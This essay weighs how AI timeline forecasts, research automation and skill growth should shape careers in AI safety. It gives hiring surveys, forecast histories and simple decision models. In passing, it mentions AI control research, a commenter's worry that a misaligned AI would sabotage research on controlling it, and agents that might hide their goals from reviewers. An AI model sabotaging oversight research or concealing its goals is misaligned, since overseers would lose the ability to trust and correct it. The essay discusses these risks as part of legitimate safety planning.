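Organisations that struggle to hire mostly want people who already know how to run things. For its *Survey results* (2025), the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. They had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understood AI safety. The hiring managers in BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* most wanted people who could lead work independently. Kairos, which helps newcomers enter the field, expanded in 2026 partly because it saw a growing shortage of generalists (people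 who can manage programmes and organisations) and found funding easier to get.

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the technical shortage in the last quarter of 2025. The interviewees lacked senior researchers who could supervise others. A senior researcher can take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so organisations hire people who need little help and turn away many who might become good with training. As a result, a field can have thousands of applicants and still have a labour shortage. More money doesn't solve the problem quickly, because it takes years to become a good supervisor. MATS's *Summer 2026* has 100 mentors for 120 fellows, which gives an idea of how much supervision newcomers get.

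An experienced researcher who joins now may therefore add more than their own work. Suppose they supervise three juniors whom nobody else had time to train, and each junior does half as much useful research as a senior colleague. If supervision takes half of the senior researcher's time, the four of them produce twice what the senior researcher would have produced alone. A fourth junior without a supervisor would add much less.

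Funders are short of people too. Coefficient Giving says that it is limited mainly by staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the next several years, and most of that money still needs someone to find and vet projects for it. METR, which measured the acceleration at Anthropic, has about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff to start one or two each quarter.

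Money still matters. In a funding round run through Manifund, 581 applicants competed for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the money paid for 33. Small new projects may go unfunded even while established organisations can't hire fast enough to spend what they have. Coefficient Giving also argues that money is worth more today than in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

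These surveys support early work mainly for people who can already lead, supervise or run an organisation. They are weaker evidence than their agreement suggests. The respondents were not a random sample, and most of the organisations that ran the surveys were recruiting, training or placing people. An employer who says good candidates are scarce may also mean they are scarce at the salary on offer. Better evidence would be how long jobs stay unfilled, and how much worse employers think their second-choice candidate would have been.

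### What AI can already do

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI estimates that their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The ratio of successes to failures on the shorter tasks almost tripled in those seven months. If it kept growing at that rate, agents would complete about 71% of them in May 2027 and 87% in December 2027.

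That projection could easily be wrong, because the tasks may have changed. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and they may have learned to pick ones that agents do well, or started giving them harder ones. Agents' success also varies greatly with the type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two more from the same study, taken from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

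| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The 29% is especially relevant to safety because much safety research consists of building tests of how a model behaves. But OpenAI's figures cover AI research in general, and nobody has published comparable figures for safety research alone.

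Agents are also weak at deciding what to do. In OpenAI's September data, they rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that their work can look finished but contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to fix. Safety researchers at OpenAI said people had come up with all the main ideas they used for the company's two latest models. Some of their colleagues who work on the initial training of models had developed ideas with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all confident this would last.

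OpenAI also asked 101 research employees what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that trade is worth making only when agents raise each remaining person's output by at least two thirds. That is a large effect, but the median respondent would still want to keep most of the team.

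### Before automation or during it

People draw opposite conclusions from figures like these. Some think human research is worth most before AI can do it, because one more human will add very little once a company can run the equivalent of a million researchers. They conclude that anyone who wants to contribute should do so now. Others think the best time will be during automation, when a person who can direct and check AI researchers will get far more done than anyone can today.

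Which is right depends on how much influence a person keeps. Suppose the safety field does 10 units of research this year and, with AI, 200 units next year. Someone responsible for a thousandth of the research in both years achieves twenty times as much next year. If AI needs so little direction that their share falls to one part in 20,000, they achieve the same in both years, and if it falls further, they should concentrate on this year. This assumes that next year's research is sound and comes in time to prevent a catastrophe, and doubt about either is another reason to work early.

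So far the evidence favours work that involves directing and checking AI. At OpenAI, human time on safety rose by 77% in the same months that agents took over more tasks, although the Hugging Face attack explains some of the increase. The people MATS interviewed said senior engineers get much more from AI tools than juniors, because they notice and correct badly designed code that juniors tend to accept. They expected demand for junior staff who carry out technical tasks to fall within two to five years, and demand for research judgement to rise. In June, OpenAI expected that AI would do a significant fraction of its research "in tandem with our own researchers" by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026).

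But that evidence describes partial automation. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 10 of them spent on choosing the question and checking the answer. If AI does the other 90, one person can oversee ten times as many projects. If AI then learns to do the last 10 as well, the project no longer needs anyone. The value of a person's work could rise steeply for several years and then collapse, and we couldn't predict from the rise when the collapse would come.

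In 2023, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely even when it might be working against its users, made plans for two periods. In the "midgame", AI is a mainstream interest but AGI isn't imminent, and safety work is largely practice for later. In the "endgame", companies know they are building models that could soon transform the world or try to take it over. Shlegeris thought people would then mostly apply existing safety methods, because there would be little time to invent new ones unless AI did most of the work.

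He had assumed that he would do most of his good in the midgame, but became less sure after several weeks of thought. Someone who had spent four years on one safety problem could be extremely useful to an AI company that suddenly had to solve it, and someone who knew a subject well could lead a research group of AIs. He planned to spend about 70% of his effort on succeeding in the midgame and 20% on learning things with no immediate use.

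For planning purposes, Shlegeris allowed four years for the midgame and three for the endgame, so the endgame would start in 2027. He expected the midgame to last longer than four years, but by his definition it may already be ending. In June 2026, OpenAI's leaders wrote that within a few years AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress. If the endgame is about to begin, someone starting now has little time for the practice Shlegeris had in mind, and people who spent the past three years on a safety problem will soon learn how useful that work was.

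### Handing unfinished research to AI

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, posted on LessWrong in 2025, argues that research people can't finish before advanced AI arrives can still be worth doing, because AI may be able to finish it. If people have already made some progress on a difficult subject, they can ask AI to continue in that direction and rely less on its own judgement about what matters. The lead-time formula from the start of this discussion doesn't count this benefit, so it treats a twenty-year research programme as worth almost nothing if advanced AI arrives in three years.

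The post applies this mainly to theoretical subjects, such as how an ideal agent should make decisions, which nobody expects to become useful in practice for decades. Research on today's models is more likely to be useful before any handover.

Commenters objected that somebody has to want the research. If the leading companies keep most of their computing power for themselves, their managers will decide what AI researchers study and may ignore unfashionable theories. One commenter replied that companies sell access to models almost as good as their best, so outsiders could continue the work. That works only if the companies keep selling such access and the research doesn't need much computing power.

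A more basic objection is that the same hours could be spent on work that helps sooner. One reader guessed that short timelines make long-range research a tenth as useful, and suspected that researchers liked the argument because it excused them from changing subject. Giving AI a mistaken theory to build on could also do harm. Another reader thought the plan failed from the start because the AI meant to complete the safety research would itself be unsafe. An AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to sabotage research on controlling it.

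These objections leave a narrower, more convincing argument. The most useful things to hand over are a clear account of the problem and a way to tell whether a proposed solution works, because both make it easier to use an AI that people don't fully trust. Engineering can wait until AI makes it easy, but work that inherently takes a long time can't. One commenter gave the example of research on ageing, where scientists have to follow people for years and a more intelligent analyst can't produce the missing data.

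Researchers could test the argument before anyone depends on it by giving one group of AI agents a half-finished theory and another group only a description of the problem. Experts would then judge the results without knowing which group produced them. If the first group does no better, the case for unfinished theory is much weaker.

### When people should stop

Anyone who expects AI to take over safety research also has to decide when people should stop doing it. People should stop doing a particular task when AI does it at least as well for less money, and people can check the result without repeating the work. Agents may soon meet both conditions for monitoring training runs. But even if agents matched human experts at judging whether a model is hiding its goals, people would still have good reason to keep doing that work, because the agents might have the same fault they were looking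 for.

A researcher could therefore stop writing code for experiments years before it made sense to stop choosing experiments and checking them. The length of that gap matters more to someone starting a career than the date when AI can do most research tasks, and OpenAI's success rates don't measure it. A better guide would be the hours people spend reviewing each project and the number of serious errors they find when they check a sample thoroughly. If review time fell and errors stayed rare, people would be needed less and less. If agents instead produced a growing amount of research that nobody had time to review, an additional person able to check it would be more valuable than before.

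## How far a changed forecast should change a plan

Someone who chooses work based partly on when they expect advanced AI to arrive has to reconsider that choice when forecasts change. Since 2020, prominent forecasters have moved their predicted dates earlier by decades, then later by a few years, then earlier again.

### How much the dates have moved

Over four years, the average estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus of the time left until AGI fell from 50 years to five, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The estimate then rose, and in February 2026 Metaculus users gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, two years later than they had forecast a year before. 80,000 Hours considers their four-part definition of AGI too strict, because it requires general robotic abilities and robotics lags behind other AI, and too lenient, because a system could meet it and still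 be unable to do most remote jobs.

Other groups' forecasts also moved earlier in the early years. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, published AI researchers' median date for AI that does every task better or more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. The researchers surveyed in 2022 didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

The most detailed public record of changing forecasts comes from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The table gives their median dates for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 are from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half announced in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

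| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Some of these changes had better reasons than others. Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 because he had badly underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. He no longer remembers exactly why he then moved it to 2038, and he thinks he moved it to 2035 at least partly because he was spending a lot of time with people who expected AI sooner. In 2025 he moved it later after correcting errors in the group's model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

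Many others pushed their forecasts back that year. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains why Ryan Greenblatt cut his probability of fully automated AI R&D by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He had come to doubt that AI would reliably complete month-long tasks by the start of 2028, because the length of task it could manage would have to double every 96 days, twice as fast as the long-run trend. Malcolm Murray, a specialist in AI risk management, thought people had noticed how uneven AI's abilities were and how much real-world inertia would slow its effects, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră cu privire la* (2026).

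The forecasts changed direction again in early 2026. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The length of coding task that AI could complete had kept growing quickly with new models, and both men now thought it was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. One of the new models, Claude Opus 4.6, also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years to one. By August his median was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030.

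The sharpest change came in November, when Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress so much by then was less than 4%. When something so unlikely happens, either the model or the new measurement is wrong, and they have only preliminary ideas about what might be wrong with the model.

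### Whether postponement discredits the forecasters

In 2025, the *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later, and critics took this as an admission of failure. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that American policy and much of the economy now rested on an idea with no sound analysis behind it. He was certain that AGI would not come during Donald Trump's second term.

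Press reports made the postponement look larger than it was. Several newspapers compared the most likely year in *AI 2027* with the authors' later medians, although Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by the time the scenario was published. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the authors kept the story in 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026.

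A more careful criticism appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum late in 2025. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* compares AGI forecasts with Elon Musk's repeated promises, since about 2018, that fully self-driving Teslas were roughly a year away. The writer accepts that moving a date is fine, but says people who keep having to move it should re-examine their basic assumptions, even if they reach the same conclusions. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* had a similar complaint about Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had predicted something like AGI in two to three years and, twenty months later, still seemed to be predicting it in two to three years.

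However, a forecast date can keep receding for a long time without the forecaster making a mistake. Suppose a forecaster gives advanced AI a 13% chance of arriving each year, which puts the median arrival date about five years away. If a year passes without advanced AI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median is still about five years away, so the predicted date has moved a year later.

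The forecaster should lose credibility according to how many years pass without AI and how much probability they had put on AI arriving in those years. Suppose we start out thinking this forecaster is as likely to be right as another whose median is 30 years away. After one year without AI, the chance that the first forecaster is right drops only from 50% to 47%. After seven years it is 31%. If someone instead gives a product an 80% chance of arriving within a year, and does so seven years in a row, the chance of being wrong every time is about one in 78,000 on those numbers. Musk's record should therefore damage his credibility much more than a few years without AI should damage that of someone with a broad forecast.

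Kokotajlo's median moved by two and a half years in nine months. The passage of time can't explain all of that, so he had changed his mind about the speed of progress. A forecaster who can predict that the next revision will be later ought to make it now, but Kokotajlo's revisions have gone in both directions. In November 2020 he gave about a 50% chance of passing a point of no return by 2030. Over the next five years his forecast moved earlier and then later, and in November 2025 he was saying "around 2030" again. His group had promised to revise in both directions, and in 2026 it did.

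Predictions about the years before AGI provide a better test, because people can check them sooner. In April, the group estimated that events were unfolding about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and in August it raised the estimate to 70–90%. A post on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came largely from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's boost to productivity was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted for that point. By November, Lifland and colleagues had inferred from METR's report that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. If both assessments were sound, the change within a few months was enormous, but it seems at least as likely that nobody can yet measure this effect well. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* notes that METR relied on Anthropic's own measure of AI capability instead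 of the better-known public one.

Forecasters overestimated AI progress in 2025, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* advises them as a group not to change their views much as a result. Individuals may have more to reconsider. Disappointing benchmark scores count more against people who expected human-level AI before 2030, because they tended to predict higher scores than people who expected it later.

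Sceptics have made bad predictions too. Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* accuses Pinker of having thought, with each generation of OpenAI's language models since 2019, that AI was unlikely to get much more intelligent. Marcus's confident claim about Trump's term can still come true, but many informed people now think it could be proved false within about a year. The forum writer's view that AI had little practical value for businesses now looks wrong, since Anthropic's coding agent alone was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026.

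Forecasts can also do harm whether or not they are accurate. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who warned that AGI was near gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that language models were vital to the nation, which sped up the race they wanted to slow. That is a reason to be careful about announcing a forecast, but it doesn't affect which date a person should privately plan around.

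### Errors in reading a forecast

In an interview recorded in July 2026, Toby Ord described fourteen mistakes he often sees people make about AI timelines. In some of them, people assume that AI research is only programming, or only making small changes and keeping whatever works. In others, they assume that money and computing power will keep growing at the same rate, that today's benchmark is the last one AI has to beat, or that a trend will lead to AGI when nobody knows what level on the graph would count as AGI.

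People also misjudge what AI can do. They are too easily impressed by a model's polished answers, treat intelligence and practical capability as the same thing, and expect all of AI's abilities to arrive together. When they read forecasts, they confuse what could happen with what will, remember the central date but forget the range, dismiss experts who disagree, and fail to notice when two forecasters use the same word for different things.

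The remaining two mistakes Ord describes concern decisions. One is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual, and the other is choosing the plan that will cause the least regret instead of the one that will do the most good. For example, someone might turn down a promising five-year project because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made it obsolete in the fourth year. Ord argues that feeling like a chump afterwards doesn't make the decision wrong.

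### When a new date changes the best option

A new forecast should change a plan only if it changes which option is best, after counting the cost of switching. An illustration with invented numbers shows how much room this leaves for forecasts to move. Let *p* be the chance that AI arrives early. A person's present role is worth 4 if AI comes early and 6 if it comes late. Another role is worth 8 if AI comes early and 4 if it comes late. Changing role in either direction costs 1. The expected values are

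present role: 4*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 2*p*

other role: 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 4*p*.

If switching involved no loss, the person should change role whenever *p* crossed 1/3. With a loss of 1 for switching, moving to the other role is better only if 4 + 4*p* − 1 is more than 6 − 2*p*, so *p* must be above 1/2. Someone already in the other role should move back only if 6 − 2*p* − 1 is more than 4 + 4*p*, so *p* must be below 1/6.

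| Chance of early arrival | Present role | Other role | Best choice for someone in the present role | Best choice for someone in the other role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8 | 4.4 | Stay | Move back |
| 20% | 5.6 | 4.8 | Stay | Stay |
| 40% | 5.2 | 5.6 | Stay | Stay |
| 60% | 4.8 | 6.4 | Move | Stay |

A forecast that changes but stays between about 17% and 50% should not change a person's plan. Two people with the same forecast and abilities can therefore both be right to stay in their current jobs, even if those jobs differ. The range is narrower for people who lose less by switching. If that loss were halved, the range would run from 25% to about 42%.

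Of two changes in the Metaculus forecast, only the first was large enough to justify a change of plan. The median estimate fell from 50 years to five. If "early" means within ten years and the chance of arrival is the same every year, that raised the chance of early arrival from 13% to 75%. This crosses the entire range, so anyone in the present role should have moved. The median then slipped from 2031 to 2033 over a year, which lowered the chance only from about 69% to 63%, too little to justify moving back.

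Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reached much the same conclusion without a calculation. Replying to Holly Elmore's criticism of the obsession with timelines, he agreed that people shouldn't adjust their plans from month to month, and should look for work that is valuable across a range of arrival dates for advanced AI. But he thought forecasts had shortened so much between 2022 and 2024 that many effective altruists should check whether their plans still made sense. General movement building, for example, had become less attractive compared with direct work on AI. Elmore replied that individual career planning was one of the better reasons to think about timelines, and that her complaint was more about how people choose projects.

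Todd was similarly cautious in spring 2026, when Anthropic released two much stronger models within a few months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he wrote that the releases might be the start of an acceleration but that it was too early to tell.

Greenblatt's revisions show why it helps to wait until a move is better by a clear margin. His probability of full automation by about the start of 2029 fell from 25% to 15% during 2025, then rose to a little under 30% by April 2026. Suppose someone in the other role had used those figures as *p*. At 15%, moving back to the present role would have been better by 0.1, even after subtracting the 1 lost by moving, so they would have moved. At 30%, they would have ended up giving up that 1 for an advantage of only 0.2. The simple rule treats today's forecast as final. If the forecast is likely to change again soon, a tiny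 expected gain doesn't justify moving.

Mistakes near the threshold at least do little harm. thezvi and the AI Futures Project are on opposite sides of 50% for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In the illustration, someone in the present role should stay if their forecast is 45% and move if it is 55%, but the better choice is ahead by only 0.3 in either case. They might do better to check their estimates of the two roles than to worry about whose forecast is right. If the other role were worth 7 in the early case instead of 8, the threshold would rise from 50% to 60%.

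Waiting for better evidence uses up a larger share of the remaining time as the date gets closer. Three months is 5% of that time if advanced AI is five years away, but 25% if it is one year away. thezvi thinks many people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going. Someone who waits for each new report and then makes a large change may be reacting to evidence that was already available.

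thezvi also argues that a plan is bad if it assumes there is more time than 2027, and equally bad if it fails without a fallback when the crucial events come later. Ord is less demanding of individuals. He wants the field as a whole to cover every plausible date, but thinks each person can specialise in the one they are best placed to prepare for. Ord's approach makes better use of what each person does well. thezvi's suits someone with no such advantage, who can avoid a lot of switching by taking work that is reasonably good in both cases.

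### How 80,000 Hours changed course

The 2025 decision by 80,000 Hours to concentrate on AGI is a useful case because the organisation published its reasons and later changed its forecast. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the decision changed how it used its staff. 80,000 Hours (2025) said a main reason was that AGI by 2030 was plausible, and noted that five years earlier most of its staff would have expected a much later date. It also saw a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms became fixed, and thought it could help more people do so.

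In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours said it planned to explain the risks from AGI, find gaps in the work on them and connect people with jobs. It would keep its existing articles on other problems online and continue to list some jobs outside AI, but would do little or no new research into careers in those areas. It acknowledged that the shift was a bet that might not pay off, and that other problems would become more neglected as a result. It still didn't think that everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI.

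One reader of the announcement was excited about the new work but sad to lose the old organisation. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building a careers service that covered many causes, and smaller groups couldn't quickly replace it or the trust and search rankings that brought people to it. The reader wanted 80,000 Hours to keep at least a lean version of the service and launch the AGI work under another name. She also argued that if transformative AI was five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to be at their most effective now, whether or not they believed the forecast.

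Staff replied that they had considered a separate website and might still create one. They said the harder question was what to do with their existing people and website, which didn't convey how urgent they thought AI was. They accepted that they might lose some of their traditional audience, and perhaps even some influence on AI, but thought that a broader focus would mean missing other audiences and failing to be open about their views.

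In early 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "AGI by 2030" on its page to AGI "within the next decade". It explained in a footnote that it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it puts neither probability above 50%. It kept the same strategy, which was consistent with the "reasonably high threshold" it had set in the announcement for another change of direction. The argument about influencing AGI before laws and norms are fixed also doesn't depend on arrival by 2030. But 80,000 Hours didn't say in the announcement what evidence would meet the threshold. It promised to work out the warning signs later and gave only general examples, such as new information about AI's likely course.

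The reader's objection is strongest on the cost of going back. In the illustration above, moving in either direction costs 1. If returning cost 2, because the old audience had gone and the researchers had left, returning would never be worthwhile, no matter how unlikely early arrival seemed. Keeping a small version of the old service running would have cost something every year but made a mistake easier to undo.

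## How skills and career stage change the answer

Two people with the same forecast can rightly choose different work because they differ in what they can already do and how fast they are improving. A senior official who thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2032 can help write rules for AI companies this year. A first-year student with the same forecast can do little this year but might do a great deal by 2032, so the student has more reason than the official to prepare for AGI arriving later.

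### Todd's five factors

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview from May 2026, Benjamin Todd compares jobs on five factors. Impact is the good the job itself does. Career capital is the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation a person gains from it. Personal fit is how well they would do it compared with other people. The fourth factor combines job satisfaction with the person's other goals. The fifth, exploration value, is what the job would teach them about which work suits them best.

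Career capital and exploration only help later, so they matter less to someone with a short time horizon. A person with 40 years to work can spend the first 10 or 20 learning and do most of their good in their fifties. A person with five years should care more about what a job achieves in the next couple of years, though Todd would still give the other factors some weight.

Exploring careers can take a while, as it did for Jess Whittlestone, whose story Todd tells in an interview for 80,000 Hours. She studied philosophy at Oxford and was most drawn to staying in the field, but she doubted she could do much good that way. She tried policy and nonprofit work, joined the Behavioural Insights Team to work on evidence-based policy, and then moved into AI ethics. She eventually led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Someone who expects advanced AI in three years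 has no time for that route and would have to test their fit with short projects.

A university freshman, writing about career planning on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, thinks effective altruists sometimes overrate personal fit, since people can learn most things. But learning takes time, so this argument is stronger for someone who has ten years to learn than for someone who has two.

The best role for a person also depends on who else is available. Suppose Ana could do 10 units of good in research or 8 in operations, and Ben could do 2 in research or 6 in operations. Ana is better at both, but together they achieve 16 units if she does research and Ben runs operations, and only 10 if they swap. Economists would say that Ben has a comparative advantage in operations. The freshman speaks Chinese and thinks this may be an advantage in AI governance, and employers do have difficulty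 finding Mandarin speakers who understand AI safety.

### Which years to plan for

Todd sets a person's planning horizon by when their own work will do the most good, which may be after AGI arrives. For people who work on AI, he expects that to be the years just before and after its arrival. If progress is slow after that, there could still be plenty to do 10 or 15 years later. He therefore thinks everyone should plan for at least the next five or ten years. He compares this with Ajeya Cotra's estimate, in a post about whether to get married, that a marriage starting now can be expected to last ten years before the world becomes too strange to plan for.

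He plans around three scenarios. In the fastest, companies automate AI R&D within one to four years, and AI systems then improve AI, making perhaps five years of progress in a year or less. General-purpose AI could arrive by about 2030, before robots are widespread or most jobs are automated. In the middle scenario, growth in computing power slows in the late 2020s because chip factories are already at capacity, and automated AI R&D comes in the early 2030s. Better algorithms may not be enough for a sudden acceleration, so companies would have to build many more chips, and very powerful AI would arrive by the end of the 2030s. In the slowest scenario, today's methods stop improving or become too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

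Todd thought the slowest scenario was possible but increasingly unlikely. He spoke before this autumn's evidence of faster AI research, which should make the fastest scenario somewhat more likely.

Young people have a reason to plan for the middle scenario even if they think the fastest is more likely. Todd told 80,000 Hours that someone who has spent ten years rising through government may be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. But a given amount of work does less good as the field becomes more crowded. He suggests that the best year to aim for is when the rising curve of a person's ability crosses the falling curve of leverage.

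The table compares the curves by showing how much good a person would do in a year's work ten years from now, as a multiple of what they could do this year. It assumes that work of the same quality loses 15% of its value each year because more people are doing it, and that work counts only if it is done before advanced AI arrives.

| Growth in ability over ten years | AI has certainly not arrived | Median arrival in 12 years | Median arrival in 5 years |
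|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 20 | 11 | 4.9 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 times | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| None | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

An official already at the height of their influence should concentrate on the present under any of these forecasts. For a student whose ability will grow tenfold, the decision depends on whether the median forecast is 5 years or 12. If their ability will grow a hundredfold, the student should prepare for later even if the median is 5 years.

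But the factor of 100 is probably too high for a typical student, because it compares a graduate with an official who succeeded. If one entrant in ten reached that level and the rest became five times as able, the average entrant would become 14.5 times as able. With a median of 5 years, a later year would then be worth about 0.7 present years instead of 4.9. Before relying on a large factor, a student should find out what happened to everyone who started on the same career path, including those who left it.

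### How long training takes to pay for itself

Todd also has a rule of thumb for training. He says a year spent becoming 20% more productive pays for itself after roughly four or five years, so it is worth doing even with a five-year horizon. More exactly, it takes five further years. A year without output costs one year's work, and each later year wins back a fifth of that. With only five years in total, the person would have four years at 1.2 times their old output, which is worth 4.8 years, slightly less than the five they gave up. In general,

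years to recover = training time ÷ proportional gain.

The table gives the number of years needed after the training ends.

| Training | 20% gain | 50% gain | 100% gain | 200% gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month course | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| One-year retraining | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Five-year PhD, no useful work during it | 25 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

A short course is easy to justify even for someone who expects advanced AI in two or three years. If a PhD made someone 20% more productive, they would need most of the rest of their career to make up for the time it took, so only a much larger gain would justify one. That gain also has to be measured against what they would have learned by working for the same period.

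The rule assumes that the person knows how long they have. If AI instead has the same chance of arriving every year, with a median of *m* years, then *t* years of training are worthwhile when they multiply output by more than 2 to the power *t*/*m*. With a median of 5 years, a year of training has to raise output by only 15%, so Todd's 20% is now enough, because half the time AI takes longer than five years and the person has longer to use the new skill. With a median of 2 years, the year of training has to raise output by 41%.

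These figures hold if early and late work are equally valuable. If the same work loses 15% of its value each year, as in the earlier example, a year of training has to raise someone's impact by about 35% to be worthwhile when the median estimate for advanced AI's arrival is 5 years away. Many people could still achieve that by moving into a field where their skills are scarce. Todd says retraining in machine learning or moving into policy can raise someone's impact by far more than 20%.

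### Sprinting or investing

The freshman's post also models a choice many students face, between sprinting and investing. Sprinting means learning machine learning full-time and trying to contribute to safety research as soon as possible. Investing means staying at university, building foundations and perhaps helping other people enter the field. The model's numbers are units of good done.

| | AI comes early | AI comes later |
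|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 |
| Invest | 0 | 50 |

If early and later arrival are equally likely, sprinting is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5 and investing is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. If *p* is the chance of early arrival, the two are equally good when

5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 50(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 48/53, or about 91%. Below that, investing wins. The freshman concludes that a student should bet on the world where they have the most leverage, even if it isn't the likeliest one, and thinks nobody should be 91% confident about something so uncertain.

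The freshman made up these numbers, as the post acknowledges, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the value of 50 for investing in the later case. If that value is 10, which is still five times the value of sprinting, the threshold falls to 8/13, or about 62%. Jack Clark estimated at least a 60% chance of automated AI R&D by the end of 2028. A student who agrees with him, and counts that as early arrival, would be close to indifferent between sprinting and investing.

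Two other assumptions are open to doubt. The payoffs may leave out the extra impact of work done when few others are prepared. The model also treats the choice as permanent, so someone who sprints and then finds that AI hasn't arrived never catches up, but they could go back to university, and would have some experience by then. The table shows how likely early arrival must be before sprinting is better.

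| Assumption | Investing worth 50 later | Investing worth 10 later |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91% | 62% |
| Good done early counts three times as much | 76% | 35% |
| A sprinter can still get half the investor's later payoff | 83% | 50% |

The freshman is right that a student can sensibly prepare for an outcome they think less likely. But a student who has never tried research can't tell whether the right number is 50 or 10. A summer project would help them find out and would also count as a small sprint.

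### The dispute over PhDs

A PhD is the most common long investment in AI safety, and people have argued for years about whether there is time for one. In 2021 a master's student asked on LessWrong, in *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, whether to do a four- or five-year PhD or become an engineer, given a 50% chance of human-level AI within 15 years. The student thought the answer depended on personal fit, on whether engineers or researchers would be more valuable just before human-level AI, and on how an engineer's work after one year would compare with a researcher's after five or six.

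If the yearly chance was constant, that forecast gave AI about a 24% chance of arriving within six years, so a student would probably have finished a PhD in time. One commenter on *How should my timelines influence my career choice?* pointed out that PhD students can contribute to safety research before they graduate. Another advised applying for jobs and PhDs at the same time, taking a job if one came up and otherwise using the PhD to build skills. A third suggested choosing the path with the best chance of doing exceptionally well, and planning for the arrival date that suited it.

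Lawsen (2023), who was then advising people on their careers, went further in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*. He thought that fit with a particular PhD mattered much more than forecasts. Metaculus users then gave AGI a 41% chance of arriving more than six years later, and a 9% chance of having already arrived. Lawsen reasoned that a six-year delay would leave someone's career with 41/91, or 45%, of its value, so a PhD would be worthwhile if it made them a bit more than twice as effective. He also thought this exaggerated the loss, since a PhD is closer to a junior research job than to six more years of school. Collin Burns, for example, was in the second year of his PhD when he published a paper that Lawsen thought valuable.

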